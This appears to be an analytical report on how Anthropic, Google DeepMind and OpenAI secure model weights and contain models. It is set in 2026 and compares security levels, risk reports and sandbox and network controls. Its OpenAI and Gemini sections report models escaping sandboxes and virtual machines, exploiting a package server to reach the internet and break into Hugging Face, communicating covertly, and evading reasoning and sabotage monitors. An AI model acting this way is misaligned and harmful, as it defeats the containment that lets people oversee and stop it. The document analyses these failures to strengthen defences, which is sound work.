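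Version 3.0 summarizes two plans for the period when AI can automate research. The first, "moonshot R&D for security", is to explore unusual ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers. The second is to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. These logs could help detect the insiders whom version 2.2 excluded, because an authorized person who copies weights leaves traces even when no access rule stops her. They would also help an attacker who obtained them, by showing where everything is and who uses it.

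The second kind of document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It must describe the measures that protect each model it covers and discuss how well they work. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with that description or to disclose noteworthy changes. It would therefore break its promise if it dropped one of the ten notable security controls in the first report, from February 2026, without disclosing it. The reports are also more frequent than the reviews under version 2.2, which required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards only once a year.

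Their weakness is that Anthropic can redact them. In August it withheld its caveats to six of the ten controls, so a control could stay on the list while its exceptions grew. Staff who see the full text provide some check on this. Anthropic used to require that all regular-clearance employees see it, but in July it lowered the requirement to at least 200 people, with the rest still receiving a minimally redacted version. It said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Having fewer readers makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

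The August report also gives a reason for caution when Anthropic says a safeguard is "in place". According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million. ai.rud.is writes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The classifiers belong to the deployment half of ASL-3, so the lapse is not evidence of a hole in the protection of weights, but it shows that Anthropic can wrongly believe for eleven months that a safeguard is running everywhere. Anthropic might find it just as hard to notice that an egress limit is missing from one cluster.

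### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31, 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the three incidents it had reported on July 30, because they happened in an outside evaluator's environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The post also described a security campaign that Anthropic had begun in early April, before the incidents.

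Anthropic started the campaign because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. It considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It paused most new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

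Two of the results directly concern weight isolation. The first is that Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The August post implies that some accounts still had standing access to these systems in spring 2026, despite two-party control over the weights and Anthropic's own 2023 advice against such access. These accounts could not necessarily read the weights, but an intruder who took one over would start much closer to them. Anthropic does not say that it eliminated these accounts and gives no figures for the reduction, so this control is partly in place.

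Second, Anthropic says it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This is an egress allowlist like the one OpenAI described in 2024, and it supplements Anthropic's bandwidth limits. Anthropic does not say how many exceptions it allows or whether the rule covers the servers that run Claude in its partners' clouds.

Other measures make it harder for an attacker to move around inside the network. Anthropic's internal services now have to verify each other's identity before communicating, so someone who controls one server can't simply pose as another. Anthropic also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run, and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

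Anthropic now plans for its own models breaking out of its systems, and for attackers using its models or others to break in. Since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its models to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes. After the July incidents, it reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In tests that used its sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that staff had misconfigured some sandboxes and that models had exploited the mistakes, though without compromising any outside system.

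The campaign went further than version 2.2 required in one respect. ASL-3 did not require Anthropic to defend against states that specifically target it, because Anthropic expected the models of that time to give them little extra ability to do harm. By April 2026 it was strengthening its defenses because it expected well-resourced attackers to want Mythos. But it has not said which of these attackers the new controls should be able to stop, and version 3.0 of its policy dropped the requirement to do so.

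## Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind has published more about the security that future models should have than about the network its researchers use today. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It recommends a security level for the weights of models that reach each one. These security levels are mostly recommendations for future models, the weakest of the four grades of claim, whereas OpenAI described its clusters in 2024 and Anthropic listed controls it had already put in place.

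Google DeepMind's safety page lists four versions of the framework: 1.0 (May 17, 2024), 2.0 (February 4, 2025), 3.0 (September 22, 2025) and 3.1 (April 17, 2026). Over those two years, Google became clearer about when protection should increase but vaguer about who can access the weights.

### The levels of May 2024

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained the company's own table of security levels, with rough equivalents from an early RAND working paper.

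| Level | Access to the weights | Other measures | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Basic access control | Multi-factor authentication; secure software development; simulated attacks | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited for the most valuable models | Locked-down checkpoint storage; development models kept apart from production models; verifiable build records | About 3 |
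| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, except for a business need | Changes to machine-learning platforms and tools to enforce this | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | Enhanced logging | About 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Generally none for humans, even with other people's approval | Confidential computing on Google's TPU chips; dedicated hardware for training and serving | About 5 |

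At level 1, storage is locked down, but a researcher outside the core team may have permission to open a checkpoint of an unreleased model alone. At level 2, Google's tools would prevent this unless the researcher had an exception. Core researchers could still open checkpoints alone at levels 2 and 3, but at level 3 they would have to use a hardened workstation that keeps more detailed logs. At level 4, hardly anyone could read the checkpoint files.

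Google said only that these measures "may be applied", and it had not yet decided which abilities required which level. If a model approached a threshold before the right protection was ready, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model didn't cross the threshold unprotected.

### From Google's own table to RAND's principles

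Less than nine months later, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the table and linked each dangerous ability to a level on RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

Google adopted RAND's principles but not its concrete benchmarks. A reader of version 2.0 can learn that a model at SL3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, but not how many people may copy its weights or what they must do first. Google quoted RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime, which is a fair reason not to promise RAND's measures but doesn't explain why Google also removed its own.

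The level numbers also changed meaning, so comparing "level 2" across the versions is misleading. In 2024, the first level above the status quo, "controlled access", was roughly equal to RAND's third level. When Google recommended SL2 for weapons and cyber models in 2025, it was therefore asking for less security than "controlled access". This didn't break a promise, because version 1.0 had not assigned a level to any ability.

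Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) restored some detail. A footnote listed measures that level 2 "may include", such as secure model storage, physical security and protection for staff devices. Similar footnotes covered levels 3 and 4.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company replaced level 2 with a new "Security Level 2+" and dropped the footnote about secure storage. Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples are:

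- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and ID verification for staff with sensitive access
- checks for tampering in training data
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with incident response around the clock

Version 3.1 also extends the goal of security from preventing theft to preventing unauthorized changes to the weights.

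The new list is more concrete about vetting staff and catching intruders than the earlier versions were, but the text on access to the weights is less concrete than it was in 2024. Version 1.0 specified which group could act alone, which workstations its members would use and when people would lose access altogether. Version 3.1 refers only to "identity and access management practices" and, at a higher security level, to measures "designed to prevent unilateral access".

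### The ladder in version 3.1

| Ability of the model | Recommended level | What the level "may include" |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ | The examples listed above |
| Has been used to accelerate AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than in the past | 3 | Level 2+, plus measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and prevent data exfiltration |
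| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 | Levels 2+ and 3, plus isolation of the weights, stronger data center security and fewer points to attack |

The framework mentions isolating the weights only at level 4, and only as something that level "may include". Google could meet its recommendations for every other threshold without a weight enclave. It may have one anyway, since Google DeepMind says its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels, but the framework doesn't commit Google to building one.

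Oddly, measures that stop one person from acting alone first appear at level 3, although level 2+ is supposed to address insiders. An insider-risk team may notice a disgruntled researcher, and a background check may keep him from being hired, but neither prevents him from copying a file he can already open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they require a second person's approval for access to stored weights, and neither waited for its models to accelerate AI research before introducing that requirement.

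Some of level 2+ may describe what Google already does. Background checks are among the additions that distinguish 2+ from SL2, but a separate passage about employees who might misuse a model lists background checks and access restrictions among Google's "baseline controls", which Google says are sufficient for now.

The threshold for level 3 has become harder to reach. In version 2.0, the level covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" this way, and the definition no longer includes the example. This excludes a model that could speed up research but that Google hasn't yet used to do so, although a thief could use it that way immediately. Google argues that it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does, so its own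 rate of progress is good evidence of what the model can do. That is reasonable for a model Google has used for months, but Google's rate of progress is little evidence of what a newly trained model can do.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, but describes them as only "marginally earlier". It says it may decide on specific measures when a model reaches the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a blog post that said building the necessary security "will take time". Some measures, such as tightening a permission, are quick, but a company can't redesign a data center between an alert and the next model.

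### Why Google doesn't recommend more

Google gives a different reason for stopping at level 2+ in each of the three areas of misuse. For weapons, it argues that the people a model would help most have low or medium resources and are unlikely to have a criminal syndicate's skill at stealing models. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond. For both cyberattacks and manipulation, it also argues that higher security would hinder innovation.

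The argument about weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights also uses them. But a syndicate with no interest in weapons could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could post them online. A user with few resources could then get them without any skill at theft. Google DeepMind says in the same table that a leak could be "highly damaging". Its reasoning is also nearly unchanged from version 3.0, where it supported plain level 2. Google has since raised the level to cover well-resourced non-state attackers, so it seems to worry more about them than its stated reasoning implies.

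The cyber argument is better, because defenders can use similar models to find and fix flaws. But a fix helps only after people install it, and a thief would be most dangerous before then. If nobody has noticed the theft, defenders may not know to hurry. Google is knowingly accepting some risk from states here, and whether this is wise depends on the cost of stronger security.

If researchers need approval for each copy of a checkpoint or can't run new code near the weights, they will run fewer experiments, including some that would have made models safer. Google doesn't estimate this loss or separate measures that slow research a little from those that slow it a lot. Requiring a second person's approval for a full copy of the weights slows research much less than moving all interpretability research onto an isolated network, so "costs to innovation" is a strong argument only against the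 isolated network.

Google's second general argument is that security does little good unless the whole field adopts it. Google DeepMind called this a "collective-action problem" in February 2025. In version 2.0, it said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It later removed that sentence but kept the claim that its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them.

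Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 27 percent. That chance falls to about 20 percent if one company cuts its own risk to 1 percent, and to about 3 percent if all three do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Google wants collective action and why acting alone still helps. Acting alone would help less if a thief who failed at one company moved on to the next.

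The argument fails for a company with a lead. If only Google has a model that can automate AI research, the whole field's security depends on Google's alone for the time being. Yet Google stresses most firmly at this threshold that the field "as a whole" must adopt level 4.

A third argument concerns the acceleration threshold. Google expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so stolen weights alone would be less useful to a thief. Google added this argument in version 3.0 to explain why models at this threshold don't need more than level 3.

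This argument has some merit. A thief who took only the weights wouldn't have Google's internal tools, experimental data or computing power, so a small criminal group might get little research done with them. But the thieves most likely to want an AI research model are rival developers and states, which have their own researchers and processors. The stolen model would also be good at building the missing tools. If much of the value does lie in the surrounding system, Google also has a reason to protect its code and workflows more strictly, which RAND's scale for weights doesn't cover.

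### Matching the security of other models

A model that reaches one of the critical thresholds doesn't have to be at the recommended level of security. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of further development or deployment, as far as security is concerned, in any of three cases:

1. The protection of the weights reaches the recommended level.
2. Google otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles".
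3. Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The second case makes sense when anyone can download an equally capable model. Guarding Google's copy closely would then prevent little harm, because nobody would need to steal it.

It makes much less sense when the comparable model is also supposed to be secret. If all three companies in the example above have a 10 percent risk, each can point to the other two and call its own security adequate, and the total risk stays at 27 percent. This can happen without any company lowering its standards, because the clause gives none of them a reason to be the first to raise them.

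Google doesn't say which comparable model it would compare against, so it could choose the best protected or the worst. The comparison would also be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic publish few figures. Google may learn more privately, especially because it hosts Claude, but outsiders then couldn't check its judgment.

A related passage has become looser. Under version 2.0, Google might lower a recommended level if its model was no more capable than "widely available" models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, the other models need only be "publicly available" with weaker security, whatever their safety record. "Publicly available" could also describe a model that people can use only through a website, where the developer's filters still apply. Stealing such a model would remove the filters, so theft isn't harmless just because a similar model is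 available through a website.

Google makes these judgments itself. They may often be sensible, but because of them, readers can't infer which security level protects a Gemini model from a finding that the model has reached a threshold.

### What Google says it already does

Version 3.1 contains one general statement about current practice. Google DeepMind says it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" using the company's common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), an approach to securing AI systems at every layer from data to applications. SAIF has six core elements: strong security foundations, detection and response, automated defenses, consistent controls across platforms, controls that adapt to new threats, and risk assessments that cover the whole system.

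Google describes the six elements in the present tense, so they count as "in place", but they are too broad to show much about how it isolates weights. A company could have all six with or without an egress allowlist around its training clusters. Google also says that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments and that it uses the results to make improvements, but the framework doesn't include those results.

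Relying on common infrastructure has advantages, because a large company can afford specialists that an AI startup can't, and an improvement to a shared platform can reach every team that uses it. But sharing also connects those teams' systems. In 2024, Google's highest security level called for dedicated hardware to train and serve high-value models, which would move them off machines that other teams use. Version 3.1 doesn't mention dedicated hardware.

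Google is more specific about how it isolates Gemini agents that browse the web and run code for users. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, each task runs by default in a microVM, a small virtual machine that the hardware isolates from others. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to, in case a malicious page tricks it into leaking data. These controls protect users' emails and files, so they are not evidence of how Google protects its weights. But Google's security levels would be easier to assess if Google gave similar detail about where code runs and what information may leave.

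### The thresholds Gemini has approached

Gemini models have begun to approach the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Google said it "cannot rule out" that Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, would approach three thresholds if it had no safeguards. The statement comes from the summary of Google's October 2026 safety report, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Two of the thresholds are the critical levels for cyberattacks and for weapons, the latter because of biological information. The third is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand its own circumstances.

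"Cannot rule out approaching" is weaker than "has reached", but the cautious reading is to treat Argon as if it had reached both critical levels, in which case Google would recommend level 2+. On Google's assessment, levels 3 and 4 don't yet apply. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Under the framework, Google therefore doesn't currently recommend isolating the weights of its most capable model or taking measures against unilateral access.

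Google DeepMind recommends a security level when a model reaches a threshold for severe harm, and it admits that setting this threshold is difficult. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company called its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. This uncertainty limits how precise the recommended security levels can be.

The stealth threshold is one of the "tracked" levels that Google introduced in version 3.1 for significant but less than severe harm. It has no recommended security level, and Google asks only that security be "adequate", again by its own judgment. This gap is surprising because Google says that security measures also protect against a model copying itself out, and a model good at avoiding oversight is the most likely to succeed.

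For this risk, Google relies partly on monitoring, and the report describes a monitoring and response platform for AI agents. Zvi says monitors check the model's written reasoning and its actions and alert a dedicated response team. He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Limits on what an agent's machine can reach would still work in that case, because they don't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning correctly. Zvi found the chapter on safety and security mitigations frustratingly vague, which he attributed to trade secrecy.

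### An outside critique

In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI gives a personal view of the latest version. The reviewer considers the update a meaningful improvement and praises level 2+ in particular, because companies increasingly recognize insiders as a serious risk. The post's opening is too generous in saying that Google "commits to" the higher standard, since Google only recommends level 2+ and its acceptance rules allow it to settle for something else.

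The reviewer's main criticism is that Google doesn't explain who makes the decisions. In its new governance section, a single paragraph, Google says that responsibilities and escalation procedures exist, but not who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also says it may involve outside experts "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information. These gaps matter especially for the clause on comparable models, because someone at Google has to decide that a rival's security is a good enough standard.

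The post also suggested that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports. The 217-page Argon report goes some way toward this. Google says it expanded its reporting because navigating the risks responsibly "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". The report assesses the overall risk of losing control of Google's models and includes independent outside testing on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Those tests cover what Argon can do for an attacker. In a test of how hard Argon would be to steal, the testers would start from a stolen employee account or a machine inside the research network.

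## OpenAI's changes to its research environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. The test environment was inside OpenAI's research network and had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them, compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been looking for the solutions to the test.

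On September 20, a research model in training got past a network filter and reached the public internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The queries were harmless, but OpenAI had meant this environment to have no internet access and had spent the previous two months strengthening such environments.

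### A second purpose for isolation

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research clusters mainly described protecting weights and other secrets from people. Since July 2026, isolation has also had to contain a model's own actions. In another July post, OpenAI said that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI's example came from a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task unrelated to hacking.

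Some controls both protect the weights from theft and contain the model. An egress allowlist that works will stop a thief's upload and a model's attack on an outside website. Other controls only protect against theft. An egress bandwidth limit slows down a thief, who has to move terabytes, but not a model that needs only a few kilobytes to question a chatbot or log in to someone else's server. Multi-party approval can stop someone with a stolen account from reaching the weights, but it doesn't restrain a model that OpenAI has started on its own machines. Encrypting a checkpoint doesn't restrain the model either, once a processor has loaded it.

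Containing a model is harder than keeping out a thief in that OpenAI deliberately runs the model inside its clusters and gives it tools and a great deal of computing power. But it is easier in that OpenAI can read the model's reasoning, record its actions and switch it off, which it can't do to a criminal in another country.

The two purposes overlap if a model copies out its own weights or finds a flaw that a human intruder could use.

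### The measures of August 2026

On July 21, OpenAI said it was putting strict controls on how its infrastructure was configured, even though this slowed research, and adding protections for future training and evaluations. OpenAI had just concluded that Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the July incident, might be dangerously good at hacking when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7. *Responding to the next frontier* lists more specific controls that OpenAI said it was still implementing, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, sandboxes, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption".

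Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in its post on pacing model development. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written or other untrusted code. This rule is clearer than what OpenAI said in 2024, when it reported using the gVisor sandbox for "some higher-risk tasks" without defining them. The rule also covers ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that grades a model's answers has to read them, and an answer that exploited a bug in the grader could give the model whatever access the grader has.

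The network measure is more ambitious. OpenAI said it had designed the new controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service doesn't give an intruder access to the internet or to other internal networks. For example, if every job downloads its software through one shared server that can connect to the internet, an intruder who takes over that server gains its connection. Under the new design, the intruder should face another barrier, such as a separate firewall that lets the server contact only a few named sites. This is a design goal, and in August OpenAI didn't report a test of it.

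OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Such services connect jobs that otherwise have no contact. The company reduced standing privileges too, which are permissions an account holds all the time. Its 2024 system already made access to sensitive resources expire, so the privileges it reduced may have belonged to automated programs or covered resources it considered less sensitive. Anthropic reported a similar reduction the same month, but neither company gave figures.

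| Measure | Coverage OpenAI described in August and September | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Required for untrusted code; many workloads not yet moved | Partly in place |
| Network isolation | Higher-risk and untrusted workloads | Partly in place |
| Removal of shared services | Those that were "potentially vulnerable"; no number given | In place, extent unknown |
| Fewer standing privileges | Reduced, not eliminated | Partly in place |
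| Checkpoint encryption | Astra and similar models | In place for those models |

### Where the encryption applies and who holds the keys

The Astra system card describes checkpoint encryption as one of OpenAI's safeguards for internal work on Astra-based models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists it among the company's steps to secure "Astra and similar models" but does not define "similar". It is unclear from these statements whether OpenAI also encrypted the checkpoints of older models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, or the copies of Astra on customer-facing servers.

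OpenAI doesn't say who holds the keys, either in these two documents or in its August posts, and that matters more than its mention of encryption. Azure, which OpenAI said in 2024 hosted its clusters, encrypts stored files by default and decrypts them automatically for any researcher with permission to open them. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who hijacks a research account. In the strongest arrangement, which OpenAI proposed in May 2024, only an approved processor can obtain a key. OpenAI hasn't said that Astra's checkpoints are protected this way.

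OpenAI had also already committed to encryption for models with High capability in its April 2025 framework, and it had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. Astra's checkpoints must therefore have received either a stronger form of encryption or protection that OpenAI should already have been applying. The only clue is the word "enhanced" in the August 7 list, which suggests a stronger form.

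On July 28, OpenAI said it had deactivated the research prototype involved in the July incident, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. If OpenAI encrypted the prototype only after the incident, its weights probably lacked this protection while researchers were working with it. Encrypting a retired model is easy because nobody needs to load it and the key can stay locked away. Encrypting Astra's checkpoints is harder because training jobs have to save and reload them and test machines have to open them, so many programs need access to the key.

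### What the changes cost

Google argues that more security would hinder innovation but doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the effect. Several of the pauses below affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| What OpenAI paused | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Immediately after the July incident | Workloads returned one by one under new controls |
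| Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | From August 7 | Workloads resumed as OpenAI upgraded them |
| RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Smaller-scale work resumed first |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Until August 28 | Restarted under new requirements |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | After the September 20 incident | Resumed October 1 |

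The slow migration of individual workloads may have affected more researchers than the two-week pause, which is better known. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs meet the requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which partly addresses the concern that strict isolation delays safety work.

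OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The monitoring consists of detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and slower, more expensive AI investigators that review suspicious cases. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

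Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The delays probably cost far more. OpenAI has called the cost "great" but has not given a figure.

### Training without the internet since October

OpenAI went further after the September incident. In OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, it described an "offline world" for models in training. Its accompanying statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), shows that this world already existed on September 20 and that the model had found a way out of it through a misconfiguration. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's statement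 gives September 20.)

The offline world consists of saved web pages, where a model can practice searching and using applications without contacting a live website. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that models keep the browsers and coding tools they need for training and may communicate only with authorized agents. OpenAI thinks training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. In 2024 it objected to the word "airgap", stressing how connected AI systems are, so it has moved toward stricter isolation for at least this part of the work.

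OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three layers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the workload from the computer underneath, and network and cloud perimeters "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This probably isn't an air gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need such connections. Unless OpenAI removed them before November, "cut off" means that a model has no permitted route to the internet, although the cluster still has a few.

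OpenAI tested the boundaries by having its best hacking models attack them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. Its fixes to open-source projects included one for gVisor.

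OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted by ETV Bharat, rules out only an escape that would have been both easy for the agents and hidden from OpenAI's monitoring. The agents could still have had a route that was difficult to use, or one that the monitors would have noticed. The second possibility depends on the monitors, and OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra could sometimes evade them on certain sabotage tasks when told to try.

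In September, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the training run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and The Straits Times reports that it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. In two hours, an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could transfer 900 gigabytes, most of a 1 TB model. The model's actual access was limited, so this calculation only illustrates how much a delay in stopping an escape could matter.

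OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At about 1 gigabit per second, roughly 4 gigabytes could leave in that time, and more could leave before the command, while the problem is being detected and the decision made. The Control Room is designed for a misbehaving model. It wouldn't stop a thief who copies checkpoints from storage, because copying them doesn't require the model to produce any output.

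The offline rule also stops applying once a model moves to internal deployment. Employees can then give the model access to more of the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on real-time monitoring. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

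### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains why a model available only inside the company still triggered such measures. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deploying a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a Critical model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm.

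In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating. The extra rule makes sense because, even if such a model is unreleased, someone could steal it or it could attack an outside system during a test.

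The rule requires a result but does not specify which controls to use. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's safeguards must cover both malicious people using the model and the model acting without authorization. It does not discuss theft of the weights. For malicious use, it describes training the model to refuse, filtering requests and watching for abusive accounts. A thief with the weights would escape the filters and the account checks, and could try to train the refusals away. Checkpoint encryption is therefore more important to the safety argument for Astra than its brief mention in the system card suggests.

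The rule also didn't apply to the models that caused the July incident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical. High models had their own security requirements, but the incident showed that a model can need strong containment during development before it reaches the level at which the framework specifically requires it. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework only partly fills this gap, because it applies mainly to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight.

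Axios reported on August 18, 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, partly to bring together the new safeguards for training and deployment (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the public standard.

In the meantime, OpenAI has introduced safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. OpenAI uses them to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed securely. The evidence includes large-scale attacks by its own models. In November, OpenAI said a model also needs a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before release. It also said it had held back a model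 called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

Safety cases could improve on a list of controls because the company has to explain why its controls are enough. But OpenAI both makes the argument and judges it, and Zvi raised the same objection to Anthropic's policy. It is also unclear how much the theft of weights counts in these cases. The evidence OpenAI has described concerns models escaping, and a model's failure to escape in a containment test is little evidence that the controls would stop, for instance, an employee with a valid key from stealing the weights.

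### What the incidents show about the 2024 allowlist

In June 2024, OpenAI said it had adopted "a deny-by-default egress policy" for its research environments and listed the permitted destinations explicitly. Its models have since reached the internet from inside those environments at least twice. The claim still appears to have been true, because OpenAI said the models had used a substantial amount of computing to find a way out in July, which they wouldn't have needed to do on an open network.

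The models began their escape from the test environment through an approved service, an internal server that fetches software packages from outside. The tests needed those packages, so an allowlist had to permit the server, and an allowlist doesn't block a permitted service when an intruder is using it. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server's software. Up to this point, the network could have been denying all unlisted traffic, as OpenAI had described.

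The next step is harder to reconcile with the 2024 description. From the compromised server, the models moved through the research environment to a machine with internet access. They then used Hugging Face, text-sharing sites, screenshot services and other public tools. These were probably not all on the list, which OpenAI said it kept short. The machine was probably an exception to the rule or part of an environment the rule didn't cover. OpenAI's 2024 post allowed exceptions with substitute safeguards. If this was one, the safeguards failed to stop the models, and the exception weakened the protection of machines that had no internet access themselves.

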